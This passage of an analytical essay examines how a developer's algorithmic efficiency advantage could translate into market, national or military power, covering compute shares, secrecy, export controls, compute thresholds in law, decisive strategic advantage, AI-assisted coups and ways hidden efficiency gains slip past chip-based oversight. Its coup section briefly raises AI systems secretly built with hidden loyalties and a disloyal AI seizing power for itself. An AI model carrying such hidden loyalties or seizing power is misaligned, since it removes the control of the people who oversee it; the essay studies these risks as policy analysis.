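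A developer whose models are behind could even have better methods. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute and scored 148 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and scored 150. Adjusted for the small difference in scores, Moonshot's training was about nine times as efficient. Unless OpenAI's methods improved ninefold in those six months, Moonshot's methods were at least as good as OpenAI's while its models were still behind.

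A more extreme pair is xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out about five months later. Their scores differ by one point, but Grok 4 used an estimated 120 times as much compute. This gap doesn't establish that DeepSeek had a large algorithmic advantage over xAI, because xAI probably trained inefficiently, DeepSeek had five more months to improve its methods, and the compute figures for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. The Chinese models may also have learned from the outputs of stronger ones, which the compute figures don't reflect.

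### Growing secrecy

Google published the Transformer's design in 2017, while OpenAI announced o1 in 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Some companies that used to release their models openly have also become more cautious. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta has moved away from open releases, according to Epoch AI, though it apparently still plans to "eventually" offer open versions. Baidu, however, moved toward open releases after DeepSeek's success.

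Companies also use some models internally before anyone outside knows about them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. METR's assessment of Anthropic later that year included models that the company hadn't released.

Even independent assessors can't tell the public much of what they learn. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that a risk report from Anthropic didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on private evidence, including results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for faster research and five passages missing from the public report. In the later assessment, as Globaia summarises it, METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement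 much more than would be ideal. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic has a good reason to remove such evidence, because information about which methods work could speed up other developers. But removing it would also hide a large algorithmic advantage if Anthropic had one.

Public benchmarks might not reveal such an advantage either. scaling01 measures a follower's lag both by how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level and by how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Kimi K3's lag was about five months by the first measure and about 11 months by the second, which scaling01 estimated by extending the trend of Chinese models to the level of Mythos Preview. If Alder made a hundredfold improvement tomorrow and used it only internally, the first measure wouldn't change, because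 it depends only on models that Alder had already surpassed.

### Methods that would spread more slowly

If Alder uses a method only inside the company, Birch can't infer it from a product or distill the resulting model. Birch then has to rely on hiring, theft or its own research. Hiring could also become less useful if AI systems did most of the research, because fewer people would know the methods.

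Selling a model doesn't necessarily reveal the method used to make it. Users of o1 could see that it worked through a problem before answering, which was a clue to OpenAI's method. But a better way to choose training data leaves no such clue, and users would notice only that the model was better.

A method that needs vast compute is hard to use even after it leaks. DeepSeek could follow o1 partly because the extra training cost it only $294,000. If the same method had worked only with more than $1 billion of training, DeepSeek might not have had R1 by January 2025 even if it had known every detail in September 2024. The cost would protect the leader from poorer rivals, but much less from other companies that could afford that much training.

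### How long secrecy would have to last

Rivals also make discoveries of their own, so a secret has to last longer than the simple lead-time formula suggests. Suppose Birch independently makes half of Alder's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. If Alder's methods improve sixfold in a year, Birch's then improve by the square root of six, or about 2.4-fold. From an equal start, Alder would have to keep all its new methods secret for the following times:

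| Alder's rate of progress | Secrecy needed for 10 times | Secrecy needed for 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold a year | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 10-fold a year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 3 times as fast as 6-fold a year | 10 months | 21 months |
| 10 times as fast as 6-fold a year | 3 months | 6 months |

If Birch found nothing on its own, all these times would be half as long.

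Secrets have not lasted that long in the cases we can time. Suppose Alder trains a model for three months with a new method, then uses it internally for six weeks before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Birch releases an equally good model four months after Alder's release, as DeepSeek did with R1. Counting from the start of training, Alder has been ahead for about eight and a half months. If all its methods took that long to spread and algorithms improved sixfold a year, Alder's advantage would be between 1.9 and 3.6 times, depending on how much Birch discovered on its own.

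At the normal pace, Alder would therefore have to keep nearly everything secret for years to build a hundredfold advantage. If AI made Alder's research ten times faster while Birch still made half as much progress, eight and a half months of secrecy would be more than enough. A single discovery worth a factor of 100 would give Alder the whole advantage at once, and Alder could keep it for eight and a half months if the method spread as slowly as in this example.

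## What modest multiples imply for the balance of power

If rivals keep learning new methods in well under a year, and nobody makes a discovery worth a factor of 100, the leading developer's algorithmic advantage will usually be modest, meaning less than a factor of 10. How much power this gives the developer depends mostly on how many chips it already has.

### From a share of chips to a share of effective compute

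Suppose Alder has a share s of the world's AI compute, and its methods are m times as efficient as everyone else's. Measured by the others' methods, Alder has m × s of effective compute and the rest of the world has 1 − s. Alder's share of the total is therefore

ms/(ms + 1 − s).

| Share of physical compute | Effective share with a 3-fold advantage | With 10-fold | With 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
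| 25% | 50% | 77% | 97% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 23% |

The starting share matters so much because better methods multiply the ratio between Alder's compute and everyone else's. If Alder has 10% of the chips, that ratio is 1 to 9, so a ninefold advantage gives it half of all effective compute. If it has 1%, the ratio is 1 to 99, and it needs a 99-fold advantage to get half.

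Alder can lead with less than half of the total, because its rivals don't pool their chips. If Alder has 10% of the chips and its largest rival has 25%, any algorithmic advantage above 2.5 times puts Alder ahead. If Alder has 1%, it needs an advantage of more than 25 times. A modest multiple can therefore change which large developer leads, but a small developer with the same multiple would still be far behind.

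The formula probably overstates Alder's gain, since companies use many of their chips to run models, and training a model with less compute doesn't reduce the compute needed to run it. Once AI systems do a large part of the world's work, the number of copies running may matter more than the compute needed to train them.

### How companies and countries divide the compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were in operation at the end of 2025. Its figures for individual companies are more tentative than Epoch's usual estimates:

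| Company | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Rough share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 million, with probably under half for its AI lab DeepMind | 25% |
| Meta | up to 2.3 million, split between frontier AI and uses such as ranking posts | 10% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 10 to 15% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 6% or more |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | 4% |

Google and Meta own most of their chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent theirs. The frontier AI work of all five companies probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

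With 1 million H100 equivalents, Anthropic would need methods 1.7 times as efficient as OpenAI's to have the same effective compute. A threefold advantage would put it clearly ahead. A developer with 50,000 H100s, roughly as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly had, would need a 34-fold advantage to match OpenAI.

Compute is even less evenly divided among countries. In 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the US think tank IAPS. If every Chinese developer had methods three times as efficient as everyone else's, China's share of effective compute would rise to 35%, and the United States would still have 58%.

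A fivefold advantage, which is within the modest range, would bring China level with the United States. But all Chinese developers would have to share the better methods without any US developer learning them. That is hard to imagine because DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish so much of what they do.

### What a multiple is worth in months

An advantage in methods also gives the leader a period in which it has models that nobody else can train. Suppose Alder and Birch have equal chips, and everyone's effective compute grows 30-fold a year, with a factor of 5 from more compute and 6 from better methods. The factor of 6 is only an assumption, taken from the middle of the published estimates. Birch then reaches Alder's present level after

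12 × ln(m)/ln(30) months.

A threefold advantage is worth about four months and a tenfold advantage about eight.

These times depend on growth that may not last. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year, so most of the growth came from higher spending. The total computing power of newly sold AI chips grows more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year. If training runs grew no faster than that, or if companies stopped raising their budgets altogether, the same advantage would last longer:

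| Yearly growth in training compute, with methods improving sixfold | A 3-fold advantage lasts | A 10-fold advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (trend since 2020) | 4 months | 8 months |
| 2.5-fold (as fast as chip sales) | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.5-fold (constant spending) | 6 months | 13 months |

A shortage of chips might slow the search for better methods too, and then these times would be longer still.

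### Cheaper training helps small developers and large ones

As methods and chips improve, training gets cheaper for everyone. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) distinguish two consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford a given capability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that every budget, including the largest, buys a better model.

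Suppose Alder spends $1 billion on a training run, Birch spends $100 million and a university laboratory spends $1 million, and none of them ever spends more. If methods improve sixfold a year and compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold, the cost of any given result falls ninefold each year. Birch can afford to match Alder's original model after about 13 months, and the laboratory can after a little over three years. By then, Alder's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start, so Alder still has 1,000 times as much effective compute as the laboratory.

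In an older projection, CNAS, a Washington think tank, combined the same two effects. It expected rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier, while the cost of training a model to any given capability fell about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year.

The example assumes that everyone has the same methods and a constant budget. In practice, Pilz and colleagues point out, the largest developers have increased their spending fastest and may keep some discoveries to themselves, both of which widen the gap. Methods that help more at larger scales widen it further, because they strengthen the performance effect most for whoever trains the largest models.

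How much power the leader gets from a constant ratio depends on what the models are for. Sometimes a small improvement produces an ability that no earlier model had. The largest developers are then likely to be the only ones that can offer it, and may have a monopoly until training gets cheaper. A small lead is also very valuable where one side wins only if another loses, as in high-speed trading, where a firm can profit from being slightly faster than its competitors. Parts of military and cyber conflict plausibly work this way, so a four-month lead could matter far more there than in the market for chatbots.

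A lead loses its value when better performance stops being useful. By the early 2000s, computers could identify more than 99% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, so a company with far more compute could hardly do better on it today. When leaders reach such a ceiling, the access effect lets everyone else catch up. The leaders may still keep their customers, though, as Google could by building its chatbot into its search engine.

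### Power in the hands of those who own the hardware

Power can still become concentrated when algorithmic advantages are modest. If rivals can copy methods within months, a developer's position depends more on what they can't copy quickly, such as large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. In 2026, spending on AI chips and data centres approached a rate of $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US GDP.

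Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, argue that data and compute have become the decisive assets, ahead of talent and new model designs. They accept that efficient methods like DeepSeek's reduce the compute a newcomer needs, but they expect the companies with the largest datasets and computing clusters to keep their advantage. They also discuss Abbott and Marar's opposing view that open data, synthetic data and better algorithms let startups compete. Each view could be right about a different market. A startup may build a profitable specialised model with a thousandth of Google's compute, but a modest advantage in methods won't put it at the frontier.

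So far, better methods haven't made chips less valuable. According to IAPS, the inflation-adjusted price of a top Nvidia chip is three times what it was five years earlier. Epoch AI finds that the cost of renting such chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. IAPS's explanation is that when training gets more efficient, developers use the gains to train larger models and serve more users, as well as to train the same models with less compute.

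Power then goes partly to companies that don't develop leading models. Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine TSMC needs to produce them. Leading developers also depend on the owners of data centres. Anthropic rents chips from Google, whose DeepMind competes with it. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one.

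Anthropic could afford this because its annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A modest advantage in methods could grow into a larger overall advantage in the same way, if better models bring in money to buy more chips. Suppose Alder starts with 10% of the world's compute and a threefold advantage in methods, which together give it 25% of effective compute. If its profits let it double its share of the world's compute, its share of effective compute rises to 43%, even if its advantage in methods stays the same. Outsiders don't know how much of Anthropic's growth came from better methods.

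Two companies could come to control most of the world's AI compute without any algorithmic advantage if their compute grew fast enough. The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, together had about 15 to 20% of operational compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% after five years. Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and the companies could hardly keep up that pace, since they would soon be buying most of the chips that anyone can make.

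### Export controls

US export controls restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. If algorithmic advantages are modest, these controls keep much of their effect. With 30-fold yearly growth, a country with equally good methods but a tenth of its rival's compute stays about eight months behind as long as that ratio holds.

However, controls can't withhold any particular capability for long. If methods improve sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now will take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 3 × 10^24 in two. A country permanently limited to runs of 10^24 FLOP could train that model after about two years and seven months if it had the latest methods. Controls are therefore better suited to keeping a rival some months behind than to preventing it from gaining a dangerous capability.

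Critics think export controls may help the rival. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, John Villasenor argued for the Brookings Institution that "scarcity fosters innovation". IAPS quotes his argument that Chinese companies would learn to train efficiently because they lacked chips, and that China would later combine those methods with its own advanced chips. IAPS accepts that the controls have pushed some Chinese companies toward efficiency, but replies that having less compute is not an advantage overall. If it were, IAPS argues, countries would put tariffs on AI chips, and universities, which have little compute, would produce a growing share of new methods.

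This reply rebuts the claim that scarcity is good for a developer, but Villasenor's argument depends only on scarcity leading to better methods. The size of the effect matters more. Controls that cut China's compute fivefold would backfire only if they also made Chinese methods, relative to American ones, more than five times better than they would otherwise have been. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was at a twofold disadvantage in early 2025, which doesn't suggest an effect that large. And whenever a Chinese company publishes an efficient method, US companies can use it on more chips.

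Controls also do little to stop some algorithmic research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute went into developing methods that well-known open models use. One of them, FlashAttention, speeds up Transformers by moving less data in and out of a chip's memory. Developing it took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in a 10^26 FLOP training run.

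### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act has extra requirements for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency and safety, sets its threshold at 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends such thresholds as a first filter, provided regulators keep updating them and also use other measures.

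Updating a threshold is hard because its two obvious purposes require changes in opposite directions, and no single number can serve both. To cover every model above a certain level of capability, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold as methods improve. If methods improve sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 after two years. To cover only the few largest developers, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold as those developers' training runs grow. At the trend of fivefold growth a year, it would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years.

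A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP soon covers many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks criticized a draft federal bill that uses the same threshold. He attributes the draft to Anthropic and thinks it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

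California's higher threshold, by contrast, can miss capable models. According to a statement in a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, by Kaplan's account. If Anthropic's largest models exceeded it, the law still covers the company, but any duties tied to a specific frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones, however capable they are. The law does not cover a developer that keeps every run below 10^26 FLOP, even if its models are as good as Anthropic's.

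More efficient methods also make it easier to stay below the compute threshold on purpose. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions the worry that companies will stop just short of 10^26 FLOP, or of the $500 million in revenue above which stricter duties apply. A company whose methods are three times as efficient as those of 2025 can stay under the compute threshold and still match a 2025 model trained with almost 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

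Distillation and synthetic data weaken the measure further, because the compute a developer spends on a teacher model or on generating data often doesn't count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law, so pretraining compute used to be a reasonable guide to capability.

California can't quickly change what its law covers. One of several changes that narrowed the bill before it passed removed the Attorney General's power to adjust its definitions by regulation, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will advise the legislature on redefining the law's scope from 2027.

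Lawmakers could rely less on compute by regulating what developers and models do. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office proposed baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Developers could also base limits on measured performance. Kaplan says OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that each company commit to stop at agreed levels of pretraining loss, among other measures, until it can monitor and understand its models well enough. More efficient training wouldn't make such a limit obsolete, although pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning.

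International agreements that rely on counting chips have the same weakness as fixed thresholds. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal under which developers could safely publish their methods because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. The plan works only while dangerous training runs need large clusters. About 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed can complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is about 0.2% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If methods improve sixfold in the following year, about 4,800 H100s would be enough to train an equally capable model in the same time, and inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters.

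## What a large advantage would imply for the balance of power

A hundredfold algorithmic advantage would probably require either one enormous discovery or a surge of AI-led research that rivals couldn't copy in time. Its effect on the balance of power would depend on who had the better method. Suppose a leader has 25% of the world's AI compute, an outsider has 1%, and all other developers together have 74%. A method 100 times as efficient as today's would give them these shares of effective compute:

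| Who has the method | Leader | Outsider | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 97% | 0.04% | 3% |
| Only the outsider | 13% | 50% | 37% |
| Everyone, after a leak | 25% | 1% | 74% |

### The leader, the outsider and the leak

If the leader alone had the method, the others couldn't restore the balance even by pooling all their chips, because the leader would still have 33 times as much effective compute as all of them combined.

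If only the outsider has the algorithmic advantage, the old leader's dominance ends. The outsider has as much effective compute as the rest of the world combined and four times as much as the old leader. Even an outsider with only 0.25% of the world's chips, the equivalent of slightly fewer than 50,000 H100s, would match the old leader's effective compute.

The outsider's position is much less secure, though. If the method leaks, the leader falls from 97% to 25% but is still the largest developer, while the outsider falls from 50% to 1%. This gives the outsider a strong reason to turn its secret into chips or money quickly, for example by selling itself to a company with plenty of both. If the leader buys it, the result is the same as if the leader had found the method.

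A leak leaves everyone's share unchanged but makes every capability cheaper. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29,000 H100s 100 days, which costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. With the new method, 290 H100s could produce an equally good model in the same time for about $1.4 million. Thousands of companies, universities and criminal groups could afford that. If the model could help someone break into power grids or design a pathogen, safety would no longer depend on the good behaviour of a few large developers.

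Defenders would get the method too, and the largest developers could use it to train far stronger models that find and fix security flaws. But an attacker needs only one system that nobody has fixed. The danger would also be smaller if the multiplier reached 100 only in runs much larger than the one that produces the dangerous model.

### From a better method to power

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination, whether or not the leader tries to use it. Bostrom thought one project would probably get such a lead if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, because the nearest rival would probably be more than a few weeks behind. If the change took many years, several projects could go through it at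 the same time.

A developer with a better training method is still far from dominating the world. The method first has to work at full scale. Alder can't be sure it has a hundredfold advantage until it has paid for a large run, and a failed run could delay it by months.

If the method works, Alder gets better AI workers, but not necessarily more of them. The number of copies it can run depends on its chips and the size of each model. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model trained with 1% of the compute is about a tenth the size and uses a tenth of the data. If the new method kept that balance between size and data, Alder could match its rivals' best model with one that takes about a tenth as much compute to run. With 1% of the world's chips, it could then run about as many equally capable workers as a rival with 10%.

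Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* points out that once AI can do most work, a country's economic power will depend largely on how much AI it can run, as it now depends on the size of its labour force. An outsider with a hundredfold advantage in training would still be well behind a leader with 25% of the chips, unless the outsider's models could do valuable work that no rival's model could do at all.

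The AI workers then have to produce something people use, which slow adoption and construction could delay for years. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, cites 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Smartphones took about four years to spread from 10% to 50% of users. Rivals could use those years to find or steal the method. Software and finance could change faster because they need little new equipment.

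Turning economic or technical superiority into military dominance is harder still. Mowshowitz suggests that AI could design weapons such as advanced drone swarms and decisive cyberweapons. Nuclear deterrence is the strongest reason to doubt that these would be enough. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of the US economy, yet its nuclear weapons make attacking it extremely risky. If a rival has 1,000 warheads, a surprise attack that destroys 99% of them leaves 10. AI might help locate submarines or shoot down missiles, but the leader would first have to build those systems, and it could never fully test them against a real attack.

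Rivals could also act before the leader succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper that Mowshowitz reviews, predicts that states will deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance, an arrangement called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. A large algorithmic advantage would weaken this deterrence, because rivals can see a huge new data centre being built but may not notice that a company has started using a much better method in an old one.

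### Whether a slower takeoff could produce the same result

Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a decisive advantage might not require a sudden jump. He accepts AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. During the industrial era, Kokotajlo argues, a country 30 years ahead of every other country could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a single ship of a new type could sometimes defeat a whole fleet of old ones. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough.

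Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Britain failed to keep its industrial methods secret because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. But Kokotajlo thinks a company can keep secrets better than a whole economy can, and would need to do so for only a few years. In the essay, he put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but the time between them stays the same. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the first car's lead in distance grows only slightly, and its lead in time shrinks.

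The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. Suppose methods normally improve sixfold a year and progress becomes ten times faster, but 90% of Alder's progress comes from public discoveries. If Alder and Birch started out equal, Alder's private discoveries would put it only sixfold ahead after a year, even if Birch found nothing on its own. At the new pace, Birch could close a sixfold gap in about six weeks. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

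It is still unclear which kind of lead wins conflicts. A commenter on the review suggested that the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo replied that this might be right. The answer probably depends on how quickly the leader can act. A six-week lead could be decisive in a cyberattack that takes a day but would be almost no help with a plan that requires new factories.

A company that keeps its discoveries secret gives up the money it could have made by selling them, and competitors that sell theirs may outgrow it. It can partly avoid this loss by selling access to a model while hiding the method. Rivals might also form a coalition, though Kokotajlo doubted that they would share research easily. He also pointed out that a successful coalition would itself be a single project with a decisive advantage.

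Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company, helped by its technology, could take control of the US government through lobbying and activism instead of having to fight it. The review estimates that a company doing 30% of the world's strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead.

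### Coups with the help of AI

Taking control of one powerful state is a much smaller task than defeating all the others. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this possibility in 2025. They start from the fact that anyone who seizes power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that soldiers and officials can refuse. If AI systems could do those people's jobs, a small group could manage without them. They describe three ways this could happen:

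- a head of state or company leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader;
- someone secretly builds a loyalty into AI systems that the army or government later adopts;
- a small group has exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

An algorithmic advantage matters most for exclusive access. A group with exclusive access needs an advantage over the institutions that would stop it. Those institutions may have much weaker AI than rival companies do, so a modest advantage over competitors could be a large one over the state. Suppose Alder's best internal model is four months ahead of Birch's, while the courts, police and army use AI that is two years old. If methods improve sixfold a year, Alder's are less than twice as efficient as Birch's but 36 times as efficient as those behind the government's models.

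The biggest obstacle for plotters is gaining control of physical force. As long as an army consists mostly of people, its soldiers can refuse orders, whatever AI the plotters have. Plotters would also have to trust their AI with enormous power, and they couldn't ask many people to monitor it without revealing the plan. A disloyal AI could take power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes an attempt by a reckless one even more dangerous.

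### Which kind of surge concentrates power

How widely power would spread also depends on what drives AI progress. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish between progress driven by better software alone, by software and chip design together, and by the whole industry, including the factories that make chips. They expect AI to automate software research before the rest, because that research is entirely virtual and its main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model.

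| What AI improves | Main delay | Who controls it | Expected concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months to train a model | owners of chips and algorithms, mostly in the US | potentially very high |
| Software and chip design | many months to make new chips | also chip-industry firms, including in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | lower |
| Everything, including chip production | years to build factories | also mining, construction and energy firms in many countries | lowest |

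During a software surge, a developer needs no one's permission, because it already has the chips and does the research in its own data centres. If the surge were large enough, one developer could pull far ahead of the others. In an industry-wide surge, the developer would depend on suppliers that could refuse to sell or demand a share of the benefits.

This is a good reason to worry more about better methods than about more factories, but it depends on the order of events. In one scenario that Forethought considers plausible, a software surge slows after a thousandfold gain, and slower growth in chip production follows. A company that kept that gain to itself would start the industrial phase with by far the best AI for designing chips and negotiating with suppliers. The suppliers might then have less bargaining power than the table suggests.

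Power can also spread across countries while becoming more concentrated within them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect an industry-wide surge to favour countries that can build quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, and say that authoritarian countries may have an edge. The result could be several rival powers, each controlled by a small group.

### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

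A modest advantage can also grow into lasting dominance even if the leader makes no further discoveries that rivals lack. Sytsma calls this a *decisive economic advantage*, where the lead keeps growing because the leader's gains bring further gains faster than the follower can catch up.

The study models two groups of countries, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. Four numbers determine what happens while hardware is plentiful. Let q be the yearly rate at which a gap in AI quality grows by itself, so that q is negative if copying shrinks the gap. Let d be the same rate for the gap in use. Let β measure how much wider use improves AI, for example by supplying data, and let ρ measure how much better AI increases its use. A lead fades only if

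q + d < 0 and q × d > β × ρ.

Suppose each gap would shrink at 0.2 a year by itself, so q and d are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, so the lead fades. If both are 0.9, their product is 0.81, and the lead grows even though each gap would have closed by itself. When hardware is scarce, a leader can also extend its lead by spending its higher income on more chips.

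Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and counted how many led to a hundredfold gap in income, rather than in algorithms, within 20 years. With a gap that large, a leader that invested 10% of its income in hardware would spend as much on it each year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten years.

| Length of the initial head start | Hundredfold gap, if investment responds quickly | If investment responds slowly |
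|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Even the longest and strongest head start in the model gives only about a sevenfold advantage in AI quality, so the hundredfold gaps come almost entirely from what happens afterward. The lead faded in about a fifth of the simulations.

These percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on how the simulations choose q. They draw it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations assume that a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. About 78% of those (1,942) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% (82) of the roughly 1,500 without that assumption. The study's headline result therefore depends mostly on whether the leader can extend its lead faster than rivals copy it, and nobody has a good estimate of that for advanced AI.

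The simulations are more informative about how much time a follower might have. In a shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that a hundredfold gap takes a median of about 10 years to develop if the lead is self-reinforcing, though it sometimes takes only three. Without that assumption, the median is about 14.5 years.

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, and then imposes strong controls that slow the leader's research and limit its hardware. These controls prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases where the lead wasn't self-reinforcing, but in only 12% of the cases where it was. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets was much less effective, preventing the gap in 19% of cases without a self-reinforcing lead and 1% of cases with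 one.

The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and stays under human control. It leaves out alliances, other countries and war. Sytsma takes no position on whether a hundredfold economic lead would bring military or political dominance, since that depends on institutions, deterrence and what the leader chooses to do.

### Oversight that doesn't rely on counting chips

A large algorithmic advantage would make it much harder to oversee AI by tracking hardware. The 290 H100s in the leak example are about 0.002% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and inspectors would have little chance of finding a secret project of that size. Inspectors also can't tell from chip counts which of two companies with similar data centres has the better methods.

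In the discussion that backslashN started about Anthropic's disclosure, one commenter concluded that secret projects get easier when training takes less compute, so an international pause couldn't last as long. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. If a model needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods then improved threefold, training an equally capable model would still take 10^26 FLOP, which is hard to hide. That is a fair answer for a threefold gain, but not for a hundredfold gain, which would reduce the requirement to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

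Lawmakers could lower their compute thresholds. Anthropic's McCandlish recommends 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, IT之家 reports, and says that relying on the higher figure alone left an incident at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside the rules. But a tenfold reduction offsets only a tenfold gain in efficiency. To offset a hundredfold gain, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to 10^24 and regulate far more small developers. David Sacks objects that small developers would struggle most with the expense of complying with a 10^25 threshold, which would help the large laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

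Rules based on what models can do would still work after a hundredfold gain in efficiency, but developers can manipulate the measurements. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could comply with a rule that sets a minimum prediction error while being as useful as a model that broke the rule.

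A limit on pretraining might even increase hidden algorithmic advantages. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning and use the wait to find better ways to train. When the limit ended, the developer that had found the most improvements could jump ahead.

Publishing the measurements also has a drawback. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki admits that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Without the figures, outsiders would know much less. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster around February 2026, but the company didn't publish the data that Cotra and Denain analysed until November.

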